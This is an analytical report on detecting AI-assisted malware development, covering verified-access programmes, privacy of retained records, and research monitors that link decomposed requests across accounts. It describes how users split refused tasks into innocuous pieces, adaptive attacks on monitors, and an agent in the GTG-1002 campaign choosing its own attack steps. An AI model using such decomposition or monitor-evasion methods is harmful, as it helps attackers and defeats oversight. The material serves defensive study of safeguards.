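Organisations apply for access on behalf of their teams. The first level, Daybreak Blue, removes the system-level blocks around OpenAI's general models. The models can still refuse some requests, such as requests to test a live system. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and offers it through a second level called Daybreak Red. In November 2026, OpenAI gave selected Red customers a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

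Approved work includes penetration testing, reverse-engineering malware and studying how attackers avoid detection. OpenAI still forbids customers from using the access to harm others, exceeding the permission a client has given, reselling the access or building it into products for outsiders. If someone misuses an organisation's access, OpenAI's contract makes the organisation pay for resulting third-party claims, with no cap on its liability, which gives employers a financial reason to monitor their staff.

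### What verification changes for detection

Verification gives a service evidence that the request itself usually lacks, such as a tester's employer and qualifications. It can also make the remaining alarms more useful. Suppose 1,000 accounts frequently do high-risk security work, of which 10 belong to malware developers. If 900 of the 990 harmless users verify and none of the malware developers do, the share of malicious accounts among the unverified rises from

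10 / 1,000 = 1% to 10 / 100 = 10%.

An investigator would then need to review about 10 unverified accounts to find each malware developer, compared with 100 before. These numbers are illustrative. But the 90 harmless people who remain unverified would look ten times as suspicious as before, even though their behaviour hadn't changed. Some would be students or people who work alone, and others may not want to send a passport to an AI company.

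Verified access is less useful if malware developers can get verified too. OpenAI acknowledges that its vetting will sometimes approve the wrong person, that its identity-checking supplier may fail, and that banned users may return under new identities. Identity checks could make it harder to spread a project over unlinked accounts, but only where the service requires them. OpenAI may never check the identity of someone who asks for low-risk components.

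### Who keeps the record, and who reads it

These measures all require keeping information about users. Storing only a risk score for each conversation would protect their privacy, but if a malware project were split into pieces that each looked harmless, the scores wouldn't show that the pieces were related. Summaries preserve more of the content, but reviewers still need to see the original text before they ban anyone.

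Anthropic requires data retention for members of its verification programme so it can monitor for misuse, but its description of the programme gives no retention period. By default, the programme also requires that people be able to review what automated systems flag. OpenAI limits human review of flagged Codex sessions to certain high-risk cases.

The privacy case against such records is strong. Because malware developers are rare, reviewers will mostly read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Security conversations can also be unusually sensitive. A penetration tester may paste in a client's source code or describe a flaw the client hasn't fixed, and the client may never have agreed to let an AI company's staff see either. A collection of such conversations would be valuable to thieves and governments. Verification attaches legal names to the conversations, which is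 particularly dangerous for researchers in countries that punish security work.

People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking legitimate questions, while malware developers can avoid the records by using an open-weight model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

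The developers' best answer is that nobody can recognise a malware project split across separate requests once those requests have been deleted. A service without that history must either help with the malware or block many more harmless users who make similar requests. History can also clear a user by showing that a suspicious exploit was part of months of ordinary testing. The loss of privacy is limited because software examines the activity first and people read only some of it. Most programmers don't need verification, and those who apply get more capable tools in return. The Vanguard USA reports, citing CyberScoop, that Daybreak customers can still opt out of having their data used for training.

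This answer is most convincing for a security firm that applies for extra access, knows the terms and can warn its clients. It is weaker for an ordinary user whose conversation is flagged by mistake, since that user never applied for extra access or agreed to its terms. Open-weight models weaken the case for monitoring but do not defeat it, because several of the people whom OpenAI and Anthropic banned in 2024 and 2025 left plenty of evidence on commercial services even though alternatives existed. But the argument does not justify keeping everything indefinitely, or letting more staff read it than an investigation requires.

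Some business customers have contracts with zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their prompts and replies. This removes much of the evidence an account-level monitor would use. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, OpenAI warned that it might add restrictions to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for defenders, where it could not see how the model was being used.

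Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models can keep it when they join the company's verification programme, but only for internal work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, Anthropic admits only customers with such an exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged activity. These customers get the more permissive access with less of the usual oversight, which makes the initial vetting much more important.

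OpenAI has had a related problem with a different monitor, which watches for Astra acting outside its user's instructions. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can examine each request and raise an alert, but it cannot join the requests into one history or automatically pause the conversation. A monitor for decomposed malware would presumably have the same problem.

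Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the required data in cloud storage they control. This should reassure clients who don't want Anthropic to hold their confidential data. Its usefulness for catching malware developers will depend on how quickly investigators can get the data after an alert, especially if the suspect works for the organisation that holds it.

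## Linking requests from different accounts, June 2025 to May 2026

A service that keeps every conversation may still not know which ones belong to the same project, as with ScopeCreep and GTG-1002. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how they linked the accounts in those cases, but academic researchers have disclosed more about their methods. In June 2025 they were testing monitors that follow one known user, and by May 2026 they had ones that group requests from all users by content.

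### A benchmark for monitors with memory

Brown and colleagues had found that a stateless classifier did little better than guessing on decomposed questions, so they built their June 2025 benchmark to compare monitors that keep a record. They define a stateful defence as one that analyses a stored record of a user's past queries and replies and blocks the user once the combined evidence points to misuse, while harmless users should notice nothing. They assume that the service can trace queries from different chats to a stable account or other identifier, so their definition describes an account-level monitor.

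The benchmark imagines a person with access to two AI models. One is weak and has no safeguards, and the other is strong but refuses harmful requests. What matters is how much the strong model adds, which Brown and colleagues call misuse uplift:

uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model − share completed by the weak model alone

If the uplift is zero, monitoring the strong model protects nobody, because the person could have managed without it. Many older safety tests have this problem. Weak models can already complete most of their tasks, so the tests reveal little about whether a monitor prevents harm. Brown and colleagues therefore set three criteria for a test question:

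- **Weak models fail it.** Otherwise there is no uplift to prevent.
- **Strong, safety-trained models refuse it.** Otherwise nobody would need to split it up. On one older set of misuse questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% without refusing.
- **Strong models that don't refuse can answer it.** Otherwise a failed attempt might only mean that the question had no clear answer.

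Few questions meet all three criteria. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions. Three strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained models refused 1,227 of those. Removing the ones that weak models could answer left 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions. The researchers treated an answer as correct if the three strong models agreed on it, so a mistake shared by all three would pass the filter.

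The biology results show why a refusal is weak protection. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all the others. When a weak model split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to about 51%. The gain was smaller for the cybersecurity questions, which are closer to malware development, so the biology figure probably overstates how much splitting requests helps someone developing malware.

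Brown and colleagues tried two ways of giving a monitor memory. The simpler one is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads a user's most recent prompts. The window holds fewer than 100 prompts because the classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. This method worked well when about half of a user's prompts were harmful. But a malware developer may also do a lot of ordinary programming, and those prompts can push the suspicious ones out of the window.

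The second design avoids this problem by keeping each user's most suspicious prompts in a buffer, however old they are. Once the classifier labels a user harmful, the service denies all of that user's later requests, which would be harsh if the label were wrong.

Both defences fail if the service cannot connect the accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that each new account may need another payment method or identity check, and that switching accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest that services make disposable identities harder to obtain. That would help, although ScopeCreep's developer evidently found new accounts easy enough to obtain to use one for every small improvement to the code.

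### TwinGate: grouping requests by purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service knows nothing about who sent a request. Its monitor receives one mixed stream of requests from all users, without account names, session numbers or internet addresses, and has to find the pieces of a malicious project from the text alone.

An ordinary embedding would place code that goes through folders far from the text of a payment notice, even if they served the same goal, and Clio would probably put them in different clusters. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an embedding model to place requests by the goal they serve.

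The method is a form of contrastive learning, which teaches a model by showing it which items should be close together and which should be far apart. Every piece of one malicious goal gets the same label, along with a plain statement of the goal itself. The model turns each request *i* into a list of numbers *z*ᵢ. For a request *i* and another piece *p* of the same malicious goal, training reduces the quantity

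loss(*i*, *p*) = −log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / *τ*) ]

where *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ measures how similar the two are, the sum runs over every other request *j* in the training batch, and *τ* controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is small when *i* is much closer to *p* than to everything else.

In an invented example with *τ* = 0.1, the batch contains the folder code and only two other requests. At first, the folder code has a similarity of 0.2 to the payment notice from the same ransomware project and 0.6 to a harmless file-management script. The fraction inside the brackets is then about 2%, and the loss is 4.0. If training changes these similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 99.9% and the loss falls to about 0.001.

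The method is asymmetric because harmless requests appear only in the sum. Training pushes malicious pieces away from them but never pulls the harmless requests towards each other. When the researchers also pulled together the pieces of harmless projects, the monitor performed far worse. Performance also fell when they left out the plain statement of the malicious goal, because the pieces then had no common point to gather around. Malicious goals were spelled out only in training, not in the tests.

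When a new request arrives, TwinGate makes up to two comparisons with the stored ones:

1. An ordinary embedding model, which the researchers left unchanged, checks whether the request means almost the same as an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision.
2. If the request is new, the specially trained model checks whether it lies close to any earlier request. If so, TwinGate blocks it.

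The second rule can work even if the earlier request did not look suspicious, because training gathers only malicious pieces into tight groups. Harmless requests should stay scattered, so a close neighbour is itself a warning sign. Without the first rule, the thousands of requests about how to sort a list would all be one another's close neighbours.

TwinGate reuses earlier decisions, so if it wrongly blocks one programmer's question, it will also block other people who ask almost the same thing, for as long as the first decision stays in the store.

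### What TwinGate caught, and how fast

The dataset has 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 malicious goals, pieces of about 250,000 harmless goals, and about 604,000 stand-alone harmless requests. The researchers kept all the pieces of each goal together when they divided the data, so the test goals were new to the monitor, TwinGate. It interrupted more than 76% of the malicious goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

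It can also wait for more evidence before blocking, but this did not pay off. With the false positive rate still below 0.2%, a smaller test gave these results:

| Close earlier requests needed for a block | Malicious goals interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Even in the fastest setting, the user gets one or two answers before the first block. TwinGate cannot avoid this because the first piece has no neighbours yet. A goal counts as interrupted if the monitor blocks any one of its pieces. This measure is generous for malware, since a developer may be able to write the missing component or find it elsewhere.

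Recall is measured per goal, and the monitor has several chances to catch each one, while the false positive rate is measured per request. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have about an 18% chance of having at least one blocked, if wrongful blocks were independent. The 0.2% rate is much lower than that of the window-based monitor in the same test, which wrongly flagged over 10% of requests, but a working programmer would still notice the blocks.

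Security professionals would probably notice it more. Sun and colleagues removed any harmless request that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. This was a sensible way to keep the labels clean, but it probably also removed much of the legitimate security work that most resembles malware development. The malicious goals came from general safety benchmarks and cover many kinds of harm. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well TwinGate would distinguish a ransomware project from a penetration test.

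TwinGate's speed is more clearly established. Its two models have roughly 400 million parameters, making them much smaller than most safety classifiers that are language models, and each processes a request once. On four GPUs, the system handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for the larger classifiers. It answered 99% of requests in under 300 milliseconds. Most users should not have to wait for it, since it can run while the main model processes the prompt.

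Memory is the tighter constraint. One GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory could search about 6 million past requests without slowing down. At 7 million, the slowest 1% of requests took over 840 milliseconds. The test ran at 1,000 requests a second, so 6 million requests is 100 minutes of traffic. Malware developers often work for weeks or months, so a service would need many more GPUs or some way to keep fewer requests.

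Sun and colleagues tried merging similar old requests into one entry and discarding the entries that had gone longest without a match. Detection hardly suffered when the store was capped at a quarter of the number of requests, even with the pieces of each malicious goal spread as far apart as possible. Detection began to decline at 15% and was much worse at 10%. A quarter of all requests is still a very large store for a popular service, and keeping it for months would raise the same privacy objections as any long record.

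The researchers also tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that adapts to the answers it receives. The attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. An attacker with a complete copy of the monitor's parameters succeeded 18% of the time. These are strong results for the kinds of attack the researchers tried.

### A monitor that groups conversations as they arrive

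*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-account monitor that relies less on a specially trained embedding and more on a language model's judgement. The researchers cite GTG-1002 as their motivation. For their tests, they built a distributed attack in which AI agents in separate sessions each do part of a cybersecurity task. A monitor that reads one session at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

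The new monitor processes each request in five steps:

1. **Score the request.** A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed it.** An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers.
3. **Assign it to the nearest cluster.** Each cluster has a centre, which summarises the conversations already in it. If the new text is similar enough to the nearest centre, it joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. If not, it starts a cluster of its own.
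4. **Keep the most suspicious entries.** The cluster stores the text with its score, drops duplicates and ranks what remains by suspicion.
5. **Call a second review if the evidence has built up.** In this review a language model reads the current request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, which may come from other accounts, and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

The monitor allows most requests without a second review. It reviews a request a second time if the request's own score is high, though not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions. The evidence is enough when the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and several entries are individually above a minimum.

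Suppose one monitor adds up the three highest scores and triggers a review at 1.5, while another reads one conversation at a time and refuses only at 0.8. Three conversations from different accounts score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Each would pass alone, but together they reach 1.6 and trigger a review. These numbers are invented, and the researchers tuned the real thresholds on separate data. The method combines weak evidence as it would for one user, but links conversations by similar content instead of a shared account.

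That substitution can group people who have never met, because a cluster is only the monitor's estimate of which conversations can be linked. Three students doing the same security exercise could easily produce three similar conversations with moderate scores, and the outcome would then depend on the second review.

Under the review instructions, the model should give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one session. It should not refuse merely because prompts mention vulnerabilities, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) or security competitions, but a coherent sequence of offensive steps across sessions is grounds for refusal. According to the instructions, the test policy is deliberately conservative and can still block legitimate defensive work.

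The monitor might wrongly refuse a programmer's request because of what strangers had written. The refusal could be hard to explain, because the service could not show the programmer the evidence without exposing other customers' conversations.

### Why clusters are cheaper than transcripts

A service could look for related conversations by regrouping everything it has stored whenever a request arrives. Clio does something similar, but on a fixed collection of past conversations, where nobody is waiting for an answer. With *N* stored transcripts and embeddings of *d* numbers, the cost of regrouping them grows in proportion to

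*d* × *N*²

Comparing the new request with every stored transcript, without regrouping, is cheaper but still grows with *d* × *N*. The online monitor compares it only with the centres of *M* clusters and then sorts the results, which grows with

*d* × *M* + *M* log *M*

With 100,000 transcripts in 1,000 clusters, regrouping would take on the order of 10 billion comparisons. Searching all the transcripts would take 100,000, and searching only the cluster centres would take 1,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why regrouping at every request is impractical. The saving from searching the centres depends on the number of clusters, *M*, staying much smaller than the number of transcripts, *N*. More varied traffic produces more clusters, so the monitor merges those that keep attracting the same conversations.

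The total cost also includes the first score, which every request needs, and the second review, which few need. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the extra delay is therefore negligible for about 99% of traffic, compared with a monitor that runs only the first step. The remaining requests take noticeably longer because a language model has to read evidence from several conversations before the user gets a reply. Running GPT-4.1 mini on every request is still expensive for a large service. A probe like Google's could presumably supply the first score for much less, but the researchers did not try this.

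### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers hid 50 distributed attacks among ordinary records of coding agents and of people browsing the web with an AI assistant. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. A false positive was a harmless conversation with at least one refusal.

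For comparison, they ran a conversation-level monitor with the same language model.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Conversation-level | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Conversation-level | 55% | 1.47% |
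| 100 | Cross-account, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Conversation-level | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor was better at both traffic levels. The last two rows are perhaps the most useful to a service because they show how much less it disrupts harmless users. To catch 85% of the attacks, the conversation-level monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the cross-account monitor did.

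The gain of 10.8 percentage points at the strict setting is less certain than its decimal place makes it look, because it amounts to about five of the 50 attacks. The five repetitions changed the harmless traffic but reused the same attacks, so they don't enlarge the sample of attacks.

Refusing only the last step of an attack does little good, so the researchers also measured time to detection, the number of harmful steps before the first refusal. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, their figure for the slowest detections was 37.2 steps for the conversation-level monitor and 25.4 for the cross-account monitor, a drop of about 30%. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks, because a missed attack counts at its full length. In this comparison, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and the conversation-level monitor caught 68.3%. Even so, a user can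 get a lot of help in 25 steps. Detection this late is more useful for investigating a long campaign than for stopping malware development, where the user may have a working program by then.

Adding harmless traffic doesn't change a conversation-level monitor's recall or false positive rate, because the monitor evaluates each conversation separately. In a cross-account monitor, harmless conversations join the same clusters as harmful ones, where they can make the evidence harder to detect or together trigger a false alarm.

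Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage persists but narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. The figures in the table don't show this narrowing clearly. The gain in recall is about 11 points at 100 to 1 and between 6 and 12 points at 10 to 1, with somewhat different false positive rates. The figures do show that detecting a similar share of cases requires a higher false positive rate when there is more harmless traffic. The monitor reached 87.2% recall at a false positive rate of 3.09% or less at 10 to 1, but needed a rate of 4.30% to reach 85.0% at 100 to 1.

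### Two months of red-teaming

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. Unlike a real attacker, they could see its scores and clusters while they worked. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to manipulate the monitor itself, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task into parts within one conversation. The second result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A monitor that missed one such session in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 29. The researchers improved the monitor during the exercise, so the final version's rates may differ.

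In the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, because testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different user names. Within a single conversation, by contrast, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. The results are good evidence that content can link accounts when people repeat themselves. Clio also found its spam networks through repetition, and OpenAI's second Russian-speaking malware developer kept returning to the same code.

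### How far this carries over to malware

None of the tests involved anyone building malware. The attack tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench collects tasks from security competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench tests AI agents on attacking and defending real-world systems. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues treated the exploit tasks as forbidden for the test, but say explicitly that they do not claim a service should refuse competition tasks. This is a reasonable way to get difficult tasks with a clear measure of success, without running real attacks. But the "harmful" conversations closely resemble what students and professional testers do for practice, while most of the harmless ones are ordinary software work. The false positive rate is therefore a very poor measure of how often the monitor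 would stop legitimate security work.

Malware projects may also be harder to group. Sessions that attack the same vulnerable program share a target, and the researchers attribute their results to subtle features that the pieces of one attack have in common and an embedding can detect. The encryption code, server and payment notice in a ransomware project look much less alike. TwinGate's training addresses this difficulty, so a natural next step seems to be to form the clusters with its embedding and have a language model review them, though neither team tested this combination.

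Another weakness is that the traffic was simulated. The harmless conversations came from public collections, many of them records of agents solving benchmark problems. Real customers are more varied, and some have legitimate projects that look odd. Sun, Zhao and colleagues later retested adapted versions of TwinGate and the online monitor in August under strict limits on wrongful blocks, and neither stopped any attacks (*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, 2026).

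The largest gap is probably the base rate. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. One of the simulated streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A system with a false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones, which a team of investigators could review. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the same 272 would come with about 2.7 million harmless ones, and the system would interrupt roughly 40,000 of those at the same false positive rate.

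That calculation assumes that the false positive rate would hold at a scale 100 times larger than any the researchers tested, but the trend between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 suggests that keeping it there might reduce recall. A service could set much stricter thresholds, though it would miss more. It could also use the clusters to decide which accounts investigators should examine first, and refuse requests only when the evidence is unusually strong. Before concluding that two accounts belong to the same person, investigators can check payment details, sign-up data and outside reports, which are unavailable to a monitor that has only the text of the requests.

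## Scoring banned accounts by risk, June to September 2026

Investigators rarely have time to read every account that a monitor flags, so a service needs a way to decide which to read first. In June 2026 Anthropic published a method for scoring accounts by risk in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) and applied it to 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Most of these accounts had used Claude to develop malware, so malware development was a poor guide to which accounts were the most dangerous.

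### From bans to observations

Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. The 832 accounts are some of those it investigated and banned that year, and it did not publish the total. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it. This probably left out many people whom Anthropic caught early, and people who used an account briefly and abandoned it.

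Anthropic produced a summary of each account's activity. The researchers picked out the attack methods in the summaries and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers work. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data. A technique is one way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

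That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, while the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, each observation probably records only that an account used a technique, not how often. If so, the data leave out repetition and order, which are much of the evidence available to an account-level monitor. Any mistakes in the summaries also carry over into the observations, and Anthropic published no error rate for the summaries or the matching.

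| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security software | 54.9% |
| Running code inside a legitimate program's process | 30.3% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

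Most of this activity is preparation. Four tactics that usually come late in an attack (gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, taking data out and causing damage) together make up only 8.7% of the observations.

The 67.3% figure applies only to accounts caught by Anthropic, which uses classifiers to look for malware. Some of these accounts were presumably caught because their owners asked for malware in a recognisable way. The sample excludes anyone who avoided detection by splitting the same project into ordinary requests.

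### How the score works

Guru and colleagues call their measure the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's intent is, their technical skill, their attempts to avoid detection, and any intelligence about them | Claude grades technical skill from the prompts and tool use; intelligence comes from public and internal indicators |
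| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is | Anthropic does not specify who judges the model's help; the API and coding agents get the most points for interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' own assessments |

The "vulnerability" part of the score is about the model, not weaknesses in the victim's systems, so the name is slightly confusing. The total places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Anthropic did not publish the boundaries between the tiers or the weights within each part.

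Security teams have traditionally scored risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues want to know which cases deserve attention, so they add the parts instead. One reason is that a person may clearly intend harm and have working malware while nobody knows of a victim, and Anthropic most wants to catch people at this stage.

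Suppose such a person gets 30 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and none for impact. The two methods give

30 + 28 + 0 = 58 and (30/35) × (28/35) × (0/30) = 0.

The points are invented, but they show why a multiplied score would be useless for catching malware before anyone deploys it.

Adding the three parts together can hide differences between users, as the researchers' other example shows. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Guru and colleagues want the score to flag this even though the user meant no harm, which seems right. But this user could also reach 58, say with 8 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. Probably only one of the two users should lose their account, so a reviewer needs to see the three parts as well as the total.

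### What marked out the high-risk accounts

Technical skill was a weak guide to an account's risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, so that they would not be comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill was therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

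The number of techniques people used and their skill grades, both weak guides to risk, are also only loosely related to each other. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This is probably because Claude supplied much of the skill. Claude may also have graded skill inaccurately, which would weaken the correlation. Anthropic did not report how well the grades agreed with an expert's. Removing the skill grade left the top six accounts in the same order and hardly changed the ranking of all 832.

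About 80% of the people had used Claude Code. Those who used only the chat website, only the API or only coding agents also had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is a little odd because the score adds points for using the API or coding agents. Perhaps it adds only a few, or chat users scored more points on other factors.

Work inside a victim's network was a better predictor of an account's risk score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, or moving from one compromised computer to others, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted the score as well. Several related activities, such as extracting stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample.

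This result follows partly from how Anthropic defines high risk. The impact part of the score counts actual and potential consequences, so a person who is already inside someone else's network is bound to score high on it. The finding is still useful, because an investigator can look for lateral movement in an account's history without first calculating a score.

GTG-1002, the Chinese spying campaign of September 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable counts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's higher score to how the group connected the techniques, with Claude choosing what to try next.

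MITRE ATT&CK has an entry for the campaign, but in June 2026 it had no technique for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack on its own, so a list of techniques would leave this behaviour out. Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE at the time.

GTG-1002's score of 100 is a weak test of ARiES. Anthropic had finished investigating the campaign months before it published the method, and its investigators assign some of the points. The method's designers would have thought it was broken if it hadn't put this campaign near the top. A better test would be whether scores calculated early in an investigation identify the accounts that later turn out to have done the most harm.

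### Ranking accounts and finding them

Malware development is too common among the banned accounts to rank them well, and it is possible to put a limit on how much it could help. Suppose that every one of the highest-risk accounts had developed malware. Learning that a particular banned account had done so would then raise the probability that it was among the highest-risk by a factor of

1 / 0.673 ≈ 1.5.

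That is the best case. A technique that is three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts raises the same probability by a factor of three to five.

These findings don't mean that a monitor should pay less attention to malware, because the study includes only banned accounts, with no harmless ones for comparison. A request for malware could be excellent evidence for telling a threat actor from someone building a website, even if it is nearly worthless for telling one threat actor from another. To show how well such requests distinguish threat actors from harmless users, Anthropic would need to report how often malware analysts, testers and students make similar ones.

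Lateral movement, or moving through networks, is the better signal for ranking accounts but a poor one for finding malware developers. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it. Even if all of them also developed malware, a monitor that relied on this signal would miss at least 506 of the 560 malware developers, or 90%.

Investigators should probably open cases based on signs of malware and use signs of live intrusion to decide which cases are urgent. An account being used in an ongoing intrusion into a hospital's network should come before one being used to refine a password stealer. The drawback is that this ordering gives lower priority to people who write malware for others to use. The ransomware seller GTG-5004 offered finished products on criminal forums, so his customers' intrusions would not have appeared in his account. Investigators could give him points for potential impact, but only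 if they knew about the sales.

A score for an account also assumes that its owner did the work, which may be false if someone has stolen the owner's API key.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of the accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that people who misuse AI are moving towards more dangerous activities without having to become more skilled.

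The gap of 22.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only one time in 20. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts in each half, but the split would have to be very uneven to change this conclusion. The serious doubts are about which accounts are in the sample and what the score measures.

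The first example concerns the sample and uses invented figures. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk threat actors and 500 at medium risk or higher used Claude in each half.

| | Low-risk accounts in the sample | Higher-risk accounts in the sample | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, with 20% of each group caught and described | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Second half, with 20% of low-risk and 50% of higher-risk | 200 | 250 | 56% |

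Better detection could therefore explain the whole rise, even if behaviour didn't change. The improvement would have to be large, with Anthropic becoming about two and a half times as good at catching and describing higher-risk accounts and no better with the others. But the timing fits this explanation well. Anthropic built new detection methods after the GTG-2002 and Vietnamese cases, which it published in August 2025, and improved its cyber classifiers after GTG-1002 that autumn. Those changes came near the middle of the study period or in its second half, and they targeted people carrying out live attacks. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed.

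The requirement for enough detail may also increase the share of accounts of the operational kind. A person who runs a coding agent for hours leaves a much longer record than one who asks a few questions, so more accounts of this kind would have enough detail if long agent sessions became more common.

Part of the risk score measures how far the model could help with the requested harm. Claude became more capable during the year, so the same request could score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would come from Claude's capabilities rather than from a change in the people using it. Classifier scores feed into the impact part of the score, so changes to the classifiers could also affect it. Anthropic does not say whether it scored both halves with the same classifier versions.

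A small increase in scores might be enough to move the medium-or-higher share from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the scores form a bell curve in which about two-thirds of accounts lie within 10 points of the average, raising every score by less than 6 points would produce that change. The real spread is unpublished, so this example only illustrates how sensitive such a percentage can be when many accounts are close to the boundary.

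The technique counts offer a partial check, because they do not depend on how Anthropic awards points. They moved in the direction Guru and colleagues describe, but not by much:

- Finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system rose by 8.9%.
- Automated removal of data rose by 6.2%.
- Developing tools such as malware fell by 12%.
- Phishing fell by 8.6%.

The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common techniques changed little. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle". Lateral movement cannot explain the rise in scores either. If the two halves of the year had equal numbers of accounts, about 94 more accounts scored medium risk or above in the second half, but only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the entire year.

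Some movement towards live operations probably did occur, since two kinds of evidence support it, but it was probably much smaller than the rise from a third to more than half suggests. The study gives even less support to the claim that more people are using AI for cyber operations, because a sample chosen for its detail cannot show how many such people there were. Rescoring both halves with one version of the classifiers, and publishing the total number of bans in each, would answer most of these objections.

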